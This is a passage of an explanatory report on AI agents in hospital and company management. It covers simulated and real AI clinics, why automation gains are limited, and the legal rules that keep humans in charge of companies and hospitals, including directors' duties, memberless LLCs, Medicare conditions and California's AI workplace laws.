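In a single day, a patient may deal with a triage nurse, a specialist, a laboratory, a pharmacist and a ward, and most of them work partly from somebody else's notes. *CP-Env* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on this chain in a simulated hospital. A model first plays the triage nurse, who questions the patient and chooses a department. It then plays the specialist, who takes a fuller history, orders tests, reads the results and decides on a diagnosis and treatment. It can order more tests or call a meeting of several specialists. The model also has to write the medical record that passes information from each stage to the next.

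Most models did poorly on the whole chain of stages. They invented facts and lost details that the diagnosis depended on, and some worked on the current stage without keeping to the purpose of the investigation. GPT-5 was among the exceptions. The models date from 2025, and newer ones probably lose less information. Zhu and colleagues took their cases from leading medical journals, which tend to publish unusual illnesses, so ordinary patients might be easier to diagnose.

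Some information never reaches the next department. Scheinker and Hollingsworth (2025), in *It's Time to Replace Steam Engine EMRs with AI-EMRs*, blame the design of today's electronic medical record systems (EMRs), which they argue keeps data in separate stores. In one of their examples, software that takes notes in a noisy room has to decide whether the doctor said "hydroxyzine", an antihistamine, or "hydralazine", a blood pressure drug. Even an excellent model has to guess unless it can check the patient's history.

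Chinese hospitals, which are adopting medical AI quickly, report the same problem. An academic quoted in China Daily's *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (2026) says some of the biggest obstacles are the lack of common data standards, privacy concerns, and the cost of labelling and storing data. Cui and Xu (2026), in *What's Standing in the Way of China's Medical AI Agents?*, also list flawed data, along with inaccurate answers and slow hospital purchasing.

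### One free bed

Suppose a 200-bed hospital has one free bed at six in the evening. The surgical department's AI agent requests it for a woman due to have a hip replacement in the morning. The emergency department's agent requests it for a man with pneumonia who has spent nine hours on a trolley. The infection control agent recommends keeping it empty because the patient in the next bed has flu. All three are doing their jobs well. Booking software can stop them from reserving the same bed, but somebody still has to decide how to use it.

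Operations researchers usually handle such conflicts by giving each goal a weight. For a clinic's appointments, the total to minimise might be

*w*(1) × patients' waiting time + *w*(2) × doctors' idle time + *w*(3) × doctors' overtime

A program then searches for the schedule with the lowest total. Scheinker and Hollingsworth write that hundreds of papers have shown how such programs could improve operating schedules and nurses' rotas. They add that hospitals use very few of these programs, largely because their record systems do not support them. Choosing the weights is harder than calculating the schedule, because patients, doctors and managers disagree about what the weights should be.

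Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, tested whether AI agents could set the weights for waiting, idle time and overtime at a clinic. Three agents, playing an intake worker, a doctor and a scheduler, rated the importance of each from 1 to 9. Their ratings differed by role and changed sensibly with conditions at the clinic. But when the agents discussed them over three rounds, the differences between roles could disappear or even reverse. Simply averaging the ratings preserved the differences. A hospital that has a "patient" agent and a "budget" agent argue may therefore find that both end up giving the same opinion.

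In a second experiment, agents chose between ways of running an emergency department. Each option specified an average waiting time and the weekly opening hours of a minor injuries unit. The agents' choices depended largely on which option came first. Adding the waiting times and opening hours to the order improved predictions of the choice in only two of six combinations of model and role.

Suppose opening the unit for 40 more hours a week saves 1,000 patients 20 minutes of waiting each, or about 333 hours in total. A manager could reasonably accept or reject that exchange, but the order in which the options are listed should not change the answer. Boresta and colleagues used Qwen3.5 models that they could run on their own computers, and larger models may be more consistent. A hospital could also ask the model every question in both orders and ignore the answers that change, though a person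 would then have to decide those cases.

Managers sometimes have to choose between better results this month and better results next year. *From Coordination to Personalization* (2025) compares staffing policies in a simulated emergency department, where one policy, called replacement, reduced delays but raised staffing costs. The paper describes a trade-off between immediate efficiency and building up the staff's capacity. If a hospital judges an AI agent only by each night's waiting times, the agent has no incentive to train staff.

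### A night without the network

Emergencies make these conflicts worse because they affect every department at once. In an invented example, a 200-bed hospital loses its computer network at 11 on a winter night, when all 30 treatment bays in the emergency department are occupied. Patients normally stay five hours, so about six leave each hour and six more arrive. Without the network, staff carry test results by hand, and the average stay rises to seven and a half hours. Only four patients now leave each hour while six still arrive, so by seven in the morning about 16 people are waiting for a bay.

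The night manager has to make a series of decisions, most of which take something from another department.

| Time | Problem | Possible decision | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:10 pm | The last printed list of patients is an hour old | Nurses check every wristband | Wards have fewer nurses for half an hour |
| 11:20 pm | More ambulances are coming | Send all but the most urgent cases to the next hospital, 40 minutes away | The other hospital fills up |
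| 11:45 pm | The laboratory can test blood but not send results | Two porters carry the results | Nobody is free to move patients |
| 1:00 am | Ten emergency patients need ward beds, and the eight free beds are in dirty rooms | Call in a third cleaner | Fewer cleaners in the morning |
| 5:00 am | Twenty operations are due to start at eight | Postpone the least urgent | Patients have fasted for nothing, and next week's schedule is overfull |

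At 45 minutes a room, two cleaners need three hours to prepare the eight beds, and three cleaners need two and a quarter. Moving eight patients upstairs frees eight bays, enough for half the people who would otherwise be waiting at seven, so calling in another cleaner may be the manager's most useful telephone call that night. But the clean beds stay empty if the laboratory has taken both porters, a decision that looked sensible because its results were arriving faster.

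If AI agents ran this hospital, the failure could remove the managers as well as their information. Agents running in a distant data centre would be out of reach. Copies on a computer in the building could continue, but they would have only the records as they stood at 11 pm and whatever people typed in afterwards, whereas a nurse can walk down the corridor and look. The hospital would need doctors on such a night, as Emanuel accepts. It would also need people to answer telephones and carry paper, but by then it might have dismissed most of its 245 office workers.

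Cotra's measure of lost output can hide this weakness when output is measured over a long period. A hospital that treats everyone on 364 days of the year and nobody on one day loses less than 0.3 percent of its annual output. It would pass even a strict 5 percent threshold, although some patients might have died that day. A fair test would score emergencies separately. The hospital could rehearse an emergency by disconnecting the agents on a quiet day, with a full staff standing by to take over.

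### An eye clinic built around AI

The best evidence on making the parts work together with real patients comes from a small clinic in Beijing, the AI-Agent Augmented Tsinghua Eye Clinic (AI-TEC). *Initial lessons from real-world implementation of an AI-agent eye clinic in China*, a 2026 paper in *Nature Medicine*, describes the clinic. Tsinghua University and its Changgung Hospital have used the clinic's AI system in eye consultations since November 2025, according to *Chinese Clinic Uses AI on Real Ophthalmology Patients* (Parker, 2026).

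The designers of an eye clinic in China planned the whole visit around AI, instead of adding a program to an existing clinic. One agent collects the patient's symptoms and history before the appointment, and another decides how urgent the case is and which tests it may need. During the visit, the system combines eye scans with other information to support the diagnosis and the choice of treatment. Afterwards, an agent handles patient education and follow-up. Piacente (2026), in *China crea una clínica oftalmológica gestionada por inteligencia artificial*, describes the AI as a coordinating layer that uses the information from each stage in the next. Ophthalmologists remain involved throughout.

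The first problem was poor training data. The system was poor at recognising diseases such as glaucoma after learning from nearly 27,000 images, many of them unclear or incompletely labelled. Ophthalmologists then supplied 1,426 good images with correct labels, which improved its performance more than the much larger set had (Nield, 2026, *China Just Let AI Run an Eye Clinic. Here's What Happened*). Its AUROC, a standard measure of diagnostic tests, rose above 0.93. This means that, given one diseased eye and one healthy eye chosen at random, the system gives the diseased eye the higher risk score more than 93 percent of the time. The percentage of diagnoses that are right is a separate measure.

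Staff used the AI tools often at first, but about five months after the start they used them in only 41 of that month's 1,113 examinations, or under 4 percent. The researchers made the system faster and reduced the clicks and typing it required. The next month, staff used it in 259 of 1,126 examinations, or 23 percent.

Parker points out that this comparison alone does not prove that the redesign caused the whole increase. The staff also knew that the researchers were trying to raise the number, and one month is too short to tell whether staff kept using the tools. Even after the redesign, staff did more than three-quarters of the examinations without the AI. Low use is a particular problem for a system whose stages feed one another, because each stage that staff skip leaves the later ones with less information.

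Some doctors at East Hospital in Shanghai hesitated to use the medical model Med-Go because its answers took 20 to 40 seconds, according to China Daily. A doctor who sees 60 patients a day and waits 30 seconds in each visit loses half an hour a day. Use also depended on whether the head of a department liked the technology, so one department can use AI while another in the same hospital still works on paper.

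The Beijing researchers concluded that how well the system worked depended less on any single algorithm than on data, workflow, doctors' involvement and supervision. They found that doctors' corrections had to reach the developers quickly rather than weeks later. They also noticed that the AI checks an eye for a given disease, whereas a doctor starts with a patient's complaint, such as blurred sight. In their view, such a clinic should be judged by whether patients' health improves, which neither the AUROC nor the number of examinations measures.

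### A hospital with simulated patients

Tsinghua researchers had earlier built a small virtual hospital in which language models play the patients, doctors and nurses (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Agent Hospital*). A patient falls ill at random, goes to the triage desk, registers, sees a doctor, has a test, and gets a diagnosis and treatment. A patient who does not improve returns the next day.

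The doctor agents learn without any change to the underlying model:

1. The agent reads the patient's symptoms and test results, and looks up similar cases it has treated.
2. If its answer is right, it adds the case to its records.
3. If the answer is wrong, it compares its decision with the correct one and writes a rule to avoid the mistake.
4. It tries the case again with the rule, and keeps the rule only if it now succeeds.

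After practising on up to 10,000 simulated patients with eight respiratory diseases, the doctor agent chose the right test for 88 percent of patients, the right diagnosis for 95.6 percent and the right treatment for 77.6 percent. If the errors were independent, about 65 percent of patients would get all three. *Agent Hospital* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with 42 doctor agents in 32 departments, covering 339 diseases. Practice on simulated patients also raised the agents' scores on questions from US medical licensing examinations.

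Agent Hospital could not have revealed either of the eye clinic's main problems. A language model writes the test results, so no photograph is blurred, and the doctor agents cannot decide that the software needs too many clicks. The staff never fall ill, and in the first version each patient has only one type of test. The developers intend to add most of the things that make a hospital hard to coordinate. DocCheck's *Doktorspielchen mit KI* lists epidemics, limited medical resources, team structures and communication among the planned features.

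Mistakes in the simulation can also appear in its patients. For example, the patient generator might give every shingles patient a rash, although some patients have pain days before a rash appears. A doctor agent could treat 20,000 such simulated patients, become almost perfect at recognising them, and still miss a real patient who has only pain. Li and colleagues use medical reference material and a checking agent to reduce such errors, but neither can supply information missing from that material.

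Simulations are still useful for finding failures. If an agent loses the record of a patient's drug allergy between two simulated departments, a hospital has good reason not to use it in real ones. Researchers can also repeat a rare emergency a thousand times without hurting anyone, and compare two rules for sharing beds under identical conditions. Success in a simulation is weaker evidence of how an agent would perform in a real hospital, as the survey *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025) also warns.

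When Tsinghua moved from simulation to real care, it gave the agents a smaller role. TechNode's *Tsinghua University launches AI-driven hospital to train next-gen doctors* (2025) describes a project that began in April 2025 to assist doctors at Changgung Hospital in four fields, including ophthalmology. According to China Daily (2025), a platform called Agent Hospital 1 followed in June with 42 AI "doctor agents". It helps patients find the right department and gives doctors advice, though patients could easily assume from the names alone that the virtual hospital itself had opened.

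### Two hospitals with plans for 2030

Sheba Medical Center, Israel's largest hospital, could become the first "fully AI-based hospital" by 2030, according to KFF's *Building the AI Hospital* (2026). In its emergency room, an AI avatar may be the first to take a patient's history, and a physician signs off on every recommendation. This matches the arrangement in the opening Sunday-night example where AI decides and people approve.

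If doctors must sign off on every recommendation, their time limits how much the AI can do. Suppose an emergency room sees 400 patients a day and the system makes five recommendations for each. If a doctor spends one minute on each of the 2,000 recommendations, the reviews take 33 hours of work a day. At ten seconds each, they take less than six hours, but few doctors could find a subtle error that quickly. Eyal Zimlichman, Sheba's chief AI officer, expects future doctors to compete with AI by being more humane than today's doctors, so his plan assumes that the hospital will still have doctors.

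Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi announced in November 2026 that it would develop an "autonomous hospital" by 2030. WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency, reports that the term excludes direct patient care. AI would write notes from camera and microphone recordings of nurses' work, and software would handle coding, appointments, logistics and other administration. Staff would check and approve AI-generated text before it entered a patient's record.

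| Hospital | Label | Who decides on care | What people check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua eye clinic | "AI run an eye clinic", in a headline | Ophthalmologists, with AI support | AI's contribution to the diagnosis |
| Sheba | "Fully AI-based" | AI recommends, a physician approves | Every recommendation |
| Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi | "Autonomous" | Doctors and nurses | AI-generated notes and records |

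Both plans could be worthwhile. In the US staffing figures used earlier, about 17 percent of hospital jobs are administrative, and nurses and doctors also do a lot of paperwork. West China Hospital in Chengdu told China Daily that its documentation agent wrote more than 1.1 million records in 2025 and saved over 300,000 hours, or about 16 minutes a record. But a hospital that carried out the whole Abu Dhabi plan would still treat nobody if its doctors and nurses left, so its loss without people would be 100 percent by Cotra's measure.

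Duan Tao, a doctor who leads medical AI work at the Shanghai hospital, expects a larger change. He told the paper that people now make nearly all medical decisions, but that their share could eventually fall below 10 percent in some workflows. For now, doctors have the final say when they disagree with Med-Go.

### Why the whole speeds up less than its parts

Companies run into a similar limit when they automate only some of their work. If AI speeds up a share *a* of the work by a factor of *s*, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

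1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*)

Suppose the invented bed factory needs 100 hours of work to fill a special order, 60 of them on design, quotations and paperwork. Agents do that part ten times as fast, in six hours. Welding, assembly and inspection still take 40 hours, so the firm fills the order in 46 hours, only about 2.2 times as fast as before.

| Share automated | Speed of that part | Speed of the whole |
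|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 60% | 10 times | 2.2 times |
| 60% | 100 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 times |

Better models hardly help once the automated part is fast. Automating more of the work helps much more.

The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the other steps don't change. Either assumption can make it overstate the gain. If AI's output needs 20 extra hours of checking, the factory's order takes 66 hours instead of 46, and the gain falls to 1.5 times. In a firm with a steady queue of work, the gain can be zero. An insurance broker that can prepare 30 policies a day but check only 12 will issue only 12, however quickly its agents prepare them.

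Software firms show a gap of this kind. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. The first two figures would fit the formula if writing code were 36 percent of the work behind a release, because doing that part 2.8 times as fast would make the whole 1.3 times as fast. This is only an illustration, since 180 percent is the top of a range and more activity is not the same as faster work. Testing, review and decisions about what to build could make up the rest of the work. The downloads suggest another limit, since customer demand does not rise just because firms can make more software.

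Profits have changed even less. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, 40 percent of firms with annual revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

The agents may still be useful. The survey counts how many firms see an effect, so it would miss growth in the effect at firms that already had one. Firms also pay for new systems before they benefit, as NovaMind's best manager did. And if every broker cuts its costs by a tenth and lowers its prices by the same amount, customers gain while profits stay the same. Output would be a better measure of capability than profit, but the software study found only a modest gain in output too.

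### Firms designed around AI

The usual reply is that these firms have added AI to an organisation designed for people. Scheinker and Hollingsworth compare this with the first electric factories, whose owners replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. Productivity rose only when they gave machines their own motors and rearranged the production process. In the bottleneck formula, a redesign can raise the share of work that AI does or remove some of the slow steps.

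The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The history of electric motors shows that redesign can matter, but it doesn't show that redesign will work for AI. The Beijing eye clinic gives some direct support, since use rose about sixfold after the researchers simplified the system. It is also a warning, because staff nearly abandoned the system even though the clinic was planned around AI from the beginning. The start-ups without employees avoid most coordination problems by staying tiny, and their founders remain in charge.

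Scheinker and Hollingsworth, who works for the health company Recombinate Health, propose that companies such as Amazon and Google buy a small hospital system and build new software inside it. They argue for the idea but do not test it. They acknowledge that care could get worse while staff learn a new system, and mention that Oracle, which bought the records company Cerner for $28 billion, has had trouble modernising its software.

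A large-scale redesign may come from a venture capital group that, according to the two authors, finalised a $485 million deal for a health system with 8,000 staff to make it more efficient with technology. The results would be most informative when compared with those of similar hospitals that changed nothing. The comparison would also have to include the number of managers the new owners still needed, since a hospital can become more efficient while depending on its human decision-makers as much as before.

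## Who may legally be in charge

A hospital would have to keep a few people in charge even if AI agents could do the work of all its managers, because the law reserves certain positions and decisions for humans. Some of these rules require only a human signature, so AI can still make the decisions that a person signs. Others require human judgement, and an organisation that obeys them cannot show what AI would do alone.

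### Human directors

A company's directors are legally responsible for its management. Many large US companies register in Delaware, whose *General Corporation Law* requires a board of one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person", meaning a human being. In Britain, the *Companies Act 2006* requires "at least one director who is a natural person". A company therefore cannot be the sole director of another, according to the *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes*, but companies may fill the remaining seats. If a company has no human director, the government can order it to appoint one within one to three months, and ignoring the order is a crime.

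British law has become stricter about who may be a company director. Before 2006, a company could have another company as its only director, as a 2017 post on Oxford Law Blogs explains. Parliament has since passed a rule that every director must be human, but the government has not yet brought it fully into force. Since November 2025, directors have also had to verify their identity. The post opposes limits on corporate directors because they prevent experiments with firms that would provide a board's services under contract. An AI developer could one day offer such a service.

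Neither country requires directors to run the company day to day. Delaware law requires a company's business to be managed "by or under the direction of" the board. It requires directors to be natural persons but contains no such rule for officers. A firm of 200 people could therefore have one human director who meets an AI agent once a month and leaves it to run the firm in between.

### What the director remains liable for

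A British director must act in good faith for the company's success, exercise independent judgement, and use reasonable care, skill and diligence. A director who follows a computer's advice still has all of these duties. Suppose an AI agent at the invented bed factory proposes a $2 million contract for steel. One director asks what would happen if orders fell, and limits the contract to $500,000. Another approves the full amount within ten seconds, as she did with the agent's last 400 proposals. If orders then fall and the firm collapses, its liquidator has a much stronger claim against the second director.

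The duty of independent judgement has an exception for acts that the company's constitution authorises. Shareholders might use it to include a clause instructing their director to follow the agent. She would still owe the company reasonable care, so she would probably have to step in when the agent made an obvious mistake. It is uncertain how a court would treat such a clause.

The agent's supplier could also be liable. In British law, a "shadow director" is a person whose instructions the directors habitually follow, and who can owe the same duties as a real director. An AI agent is not a legal person, but the company that supplies, operates and adjusts it is, so that company could be the shadow director if the directors habitually follow the agent's instructions.

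Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. Accounts kept by an AI agent are presumably company records, so a director who approved a dividend because the agent had overstated the profit would be protected, as long as she had no reason to doubt the figure. It is less clear that she would be protected if she relied on the agent's advice to buy a competitor, because the provision refers to advice from a "person". She might be safer if she hired a consulting firm that ran the same agent and presented the agent's advice as its own.

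Delaware companies can also exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith. A director who approves everything without much thought may therefore owe no damages when the agent is wrong.

### A company with no people in it

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that US law already allows a company without any human members. He introduced the idea in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) and answered his critics in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019). It uses the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible type of firm whose owners are called members and whose internal rules are set out in an operating agreement. The method has four steps:

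1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever a certain software system decides.
3. She transfers the system's hardware and any rights in the software to the LLC.
4. She leaves, and the LLC has no members.

The LLC can still own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued, so the software has most of the practical powers of a legal person. The software does not have to be intelligent; Bayern's examples include a simple program that holds money until both sides of a deal have met their obligations. It does need some way to hire a lawyer, because a company that fails to answer a lawsuit can lose it automatically. If such a company existed, it would show that the law permits software to be in charge, but not that the software could manage 200 people.

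Most of the controversy concerns the founder's departure. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written several replies to Bayern, argues that courts would not let an LLC continue without members. New York's statute, for instance, defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons". Bayern replies that the definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute describes situations in which an LLC survives the loss of its last member. He adds that Virginia's statute provides for an LLC that starts without members.

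Bayern argues convincingly that an LLC can go without members for a short time. A permanent lack of members is harder to defend, at least in New York, where an LLC generally dissolves when it has none. He acknowledges that New York and the model statute many states follow set a default time limit for finding a new member. Virginia does not, so his argument is stronger there. One favourable state might be enough, because US courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to disputes about its internal affairs.

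Bayern also describes versions in which the company still has members on paper. The founder could create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and leave both. Or she could recruit 1,000 strangers as members, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 to vote against everything. At most 980 could vote in favour, so no change could pass. Four supporters of the project, each with a veto, would work nearly as well. Keeping the founder as the only member would not work, because she could rewrite the agreement at any time and take the money.

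Courts can dissolve a deadlocked LLC, but they seldom do. Bayern points out that operating agreements are usually private and that a determined founder could lie about who the members are. Such a company would be hard to detect, but it could still be unlawful. A firm with 200 employees would find it difficult to hide who controls it, because banks, tax officials and lenders usually want to know.

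Bayern accepts that legislatures could close the gap, but in Cambridge University Press' *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), he said that regulators would find these companies very hard to prevent because so many jurisdictions and methods are available. One of his critics, Lynn LoPucki, thinks the survival of the human race may depend on rejecting the idea.

No US court had heard a case by 2021 on Bayern's theory that software could be an LLC's only partner. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 100 people had put the chance of such a case at 12 percent. Wyoming passed a law in 2021 for LLCs governed partly by programs on a blockchain, but it was written for companies that have members. Until a court rules in Bayern's favour, anyone who lends to a memberless company risks a ruling that the company does not legally exist.

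### The people a hospital must have

Hospitals face much stricter rules than ordinary companies. To receive payment from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people, a hospital must meet conditions set out in federal regulations. It must have:

- a governing body that is legally responsible for the hospital;
- a chief executive, appointed by that body, who is responsible for managing it;
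- a doctor, or in some cases another type of practitioner such as a dentist, in charge of each Medicare patient's care, and a doctor on duty or on call at all times;
- nursing around the clock, provided or supervised by registered nurses.

The rule on the chief executive does not explicitly require a human, presumably because its drafters saw no need to specify one. Even if it did, an AI agent could do the work while a person held the title.

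It is harder for a hospital to satisfy the nursing rule by giving someone a title, because a registered nurse must be immediately available to any patient who needs one. If that meant one nurse on each of eight wards at all hours, a 200-bed hospital would need 1,344 hours of nursing a week, or about 37 nurses working 36 hours each. A hospital that size has about 400 nurses at the US average of two per bed. Robots that could do everything else might let it cut that number by nine-tenths, but the law would still require some nurses, and inspectors would also have to be satisfied that there were enough for the patients' needs.

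English law relies more on named managers. A company that runs a private hospital must register with the Care Quality Commission, the health regulator, and nominate an individual to supervise the management of its services. It usually needs a registered manager as well, and its directors must be "fit and proper" persons in character, competence and health. The English staffing regulations are vaguer than Medicare's and require enough suitably qualified and experienced people. A hospital with very capable robots might therefore find it easier to argue for fewer nurses in England than under Medicare's rules, but harder to leave its management to an agent.

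Every doctor and nurse in both countries also needs a licence or registration, which requires training and examinations. The authorities can revoke it. An AI system can pass the written examinations but cannot hold a licence. Utah had to waive its rules to let one company's system renew prescriptions.

California has moved in the opposite direction. AB 1979, sponsored by the California Nurses Association, became law on 30 September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1979*, 2026). It requires hospitals and clinics to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional can still exercise independent judgement whenever AI informs a patient's care (Medical Board of California, *Legislative Analysis*, 2026). It also bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace that judgement (PYMNTS, *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*).

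The California Hospital Association, which represents nearly 400 hospitals and health systems, opposed an earlier version of the bill. It argued that clinicians already keep full responsibility and that the bill did not distinguish AI that informs a decision from AI that replaces one. That distinction is hard to draw in practice because a doctor's high approval rate for AI recommendations does not show how carefully the doctor considered each one.

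The California law contains no exception for an AI system that is more accurate than doctors. A hospital there would still need a doctor's judgement even if the system made half as many errors as doctors did and the doctor's review added errors. Supporters of the law can reply that such an exception would give hospitals a financial reason to declare their systems good enough well before anyone had run a convincing trial.

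### When no doctor made the decision

A patient who sues for malpractice usually has to show that a clinician treated her less carefully than a competent colleague would have, and that this caused her injury. If an AI system treats her without a clinician, there is no clinician to hold to that standard. She can still sue, but each possible defendant has an argument against being held liable.

| Defendant | What the patient might argue | A likely defence |
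|---|---|---|
| Supervising doctor | She should have noticed the error | She never saw the case |
| Hospital or online service | It chose, tested or monitored the system carelessly | The system makes fewer errors than doctors |
| Maker of the system | The product was defective | A clinician should have overruled it |

An earlier version of California's AB 2575 would have barred companies that developed or deployed an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that a health worker had failed to override it, according to a legislative analysis. The nurses' union National Nurses United reported that the bill had passed both houses and gone to the governor. The rule would matter most in hospitals where people approve AI decisions, because it would stop those companies from shifting all the liability for a bad recommendation to the nurse who followed it.

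US courts have also not settled whether software counts as a product. The European Union's revised product liability directive, which applies to products sold from December 2026, expressly includes software.

Suppose doctors' mistakes seriously harm ten patients in 10,000, and an AI system's mistakes harm five. The system is safer, but the five patients may have trouble proving that anyone was careless, because the hospital can argue in its defence that it chose the better option. A fund that paid every patient the system injured, regardless of fault, would avoid this problem. The hospital would then have to pay for the system's errors, so it would still have a reason to reduce them.

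Somebody has to finance such a fund or buy insurance. If one in 100,000 of Doctronic's $4 prescription renewals led to an award of $400,000, the awards alone would use up all the fees. A more reliable system would cost less to insure, but insurers would have little experience to help them estimate the risk of a new one.

Insurers also have to worry about many claims at once. A doctor who misremembers the safe dose of a drug puts her own patients at risk, but the same error in an AI system used in 500 hospitals puts patients in all of them at risk on the same day. A malpractice insurer can spread the cost of unrelated mistakes by many doctors, but it may refuse to cover one mistake that a system repeats thousands of times, or set a low limit on what it will pay.

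Payment for care is another obstacle. Medicare pays hospitals a fixed amount for most inpatient stays, so a hospital that met the staffing conditions could let AI make more decisions and keep the savings. But for an ordinary clinic visit, Medicare pays a clinician. The software payment category proposed for 2027 covers specific services such as reading retinal images. There would be no obvious fee for an AI system that examined and treated patients on its own, however good its results.

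### An AI agent as manager

An AI agent that runs a company also has to manage its staff, and California will restrict how it can discipline or dismiss them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the decision with the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews with witnesses. If that person finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use that output.

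The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system, and describe the data if the employee asks. The law does not define "primarily", so employers and workers will probably argue in court about what it means. If an agent gathers a year's attendance records and recommends a dismissal, the employer seems to have relied primarily on the agent, even if a manager reads its report before deciding.

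Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500, according to the summary in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). An earlier version would also have let workers sue for damages, but the final summary lists only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors as enforcers. If a proper review takes a manager three hours at $60 an hour, it costs $180, so complying is cheaper for an employer who expects to be caught. It may not be cheaper for one who thinks the chance of being caught is below about one in three, although other remedies could increase the cost of a violation.

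The act does not restrict most of an AI manager's work. Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reports that Newsom vetoed a broader bill in October 2025, saying its rules went too far. That bill would also have covered hiring, promotion, evaluation and job assignments, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Under the new act, an agent such as Luna, which manages the shop in San Francisco, could keep choosing applicants and setting shifts, subject to the rest of employment law. People at Andon Labs reviewed Luna's one decision to dismiss a worker, so the company may already be close to what the act requires.

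The EU's AI Act classes AI for recruitment, promotion, dismissal and performance monitoring as high-risk, along with AI that assigns tasks according to a worker's behaviour or personal traits. After a delay, the duties for these systems are due to apply from December 2027. Employers will have to put people with suitable training and authority in charge of overseeing the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers about it before putting it into use.

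| Decision about staff | California's SB 947 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | No duty of human review | High-risk |
| Assigning tasks | No duty of human review | High-risk if based on behaviour or traits |
| Dismissal | A person must corroborate | High-risk |

The AI Act does not ban a system for being high-risk, or require a person to approve every decision it makes. But the EU's data protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means, and a dismissal would normally be significant. A European company could let an agent draw up the rota under human supervision, but it would be unwise to let the agent dismiss staff on its own.

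Another Californian law, SB 951, could produce useful evidence about automation. From January 2027, if AI or other technology wholly or largely caused a mass layoff that requires notice, the company will have to say so and identify the jobs affected and the functions the technology takes over. The state will publish summaries. These will not show whether the software does the work well, and companies may prefer to blame a weak market, but they will provide a better count than press releases about companies without employees.

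### Does a responsible person make anyone safer?

The main reason for keeping a human in charge is that the law can punish a person. A director can lose her savings, her profession or, for serious crimes, her freedom, so she has a reason to prevent harm. An AI agent has no savings or licence to lose, and a memberless company can lose only its assets. If such a company holds $10,000 and injures someone who needs $1 million of care, the victim gets at most $10,000 unless the company is insured.

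A responsible person is also useful before anything goes wrong. Employees with a safety concern know whom to tell, inspectors know whom to question, and somebody has the authority to switch the system off. In the hypothetical network failure in the last section, a hospital without such a person might have spent an hour deciding who could send ambulances elsewhere.

These benefits depend on what the person can do. Imagine that a hospital pays a retired doctor $60,000 a year to serve as its chief executive on paper. AI agents make the decisions and send her a summary each Friday. She lacks the time to check the decisions and cannot stop one before it takes effect. If a patient dies because of a decision made on Tuesday, prosecutors have somebody to charge, but Friday's summary would have come too late for her to prevent the death. The arrangement may even make the hospital less safe, because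 the agents' supplier and the hospital's owners can blame her.

The threat of punishment also works poorly because a figurehead earning $60,000 a year can't pay a large damages award, so the hospital's insurance will probably cover it. The insurer then has the strongest financial reason to demand tests of the AI agents, limits on what they may do, and reports of near misses. Requiring insurance could therefore protect patients better than requiring a figurehead, though the hospital would still need a person who can halt the system at any hour.

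Besides requiring a named person to be responsible, lawmakers could require that this person understand the system, receive warnings in time to act, and have the power to suspend the system without the owners' permission. Inspectors could check this by simulating a dangerous decision by the system, without risk to any patient, and timing how long the person takes to stop it.

Giving the responsible person real power makes it harder to say that AI runs the hospital, but it may still do so. Human chief executives also answer to boards that set limits and can dismiss them, and few people would say that the board does the chief executive's job. The agents are probably running the hospital if the responsible person steps in twice a year, but she is running it if she changes 20 decisions a day.

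## Forecasts, and what passing the test would show

Forecasts of AI-run companies depend on the law and on what owners will accept, as well as on what AI can do. On Metaculus, will_aldred (2024) asked when a company above a given market value would first be "openly run by an AI CEO". In September 2025 the median forecast was August 2050 for a company worth more than $1 billion and June 2065 for one worth more than $1 trillion.

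Only 18 people had answered, and they were very unsure. In a December 2024 chart of the same question on Metaculus, the middle half of the probability runs from May 2034 to November 2091, though the chart doesn't give the valuation. The September figures also predate Andon Labs' shop and café and the 2026 tests in simulated companies, so 2050 is a poor guide to what forecasters would say now.

The word "openly" excludes a company whose human chief executive signs whatever an agent proposes. A company whose agents took over pricing, purchasing and hiring one by one might not count either, because nobody would have appointed an AI chief executive. A forecaster might see a 70 percent chance that AI could run a billion-dollar company by 2035, a 50 percent chance that, if it could, some owner would be willing and legally able to let it, and a 60 percent chance that such an owner would say so.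 Her forecast for an openly AI-run company by 2035 would then be 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21 percent. Her median date for such a company could be 2050, even though she thinks AI will probably be capable of running one by 2035.

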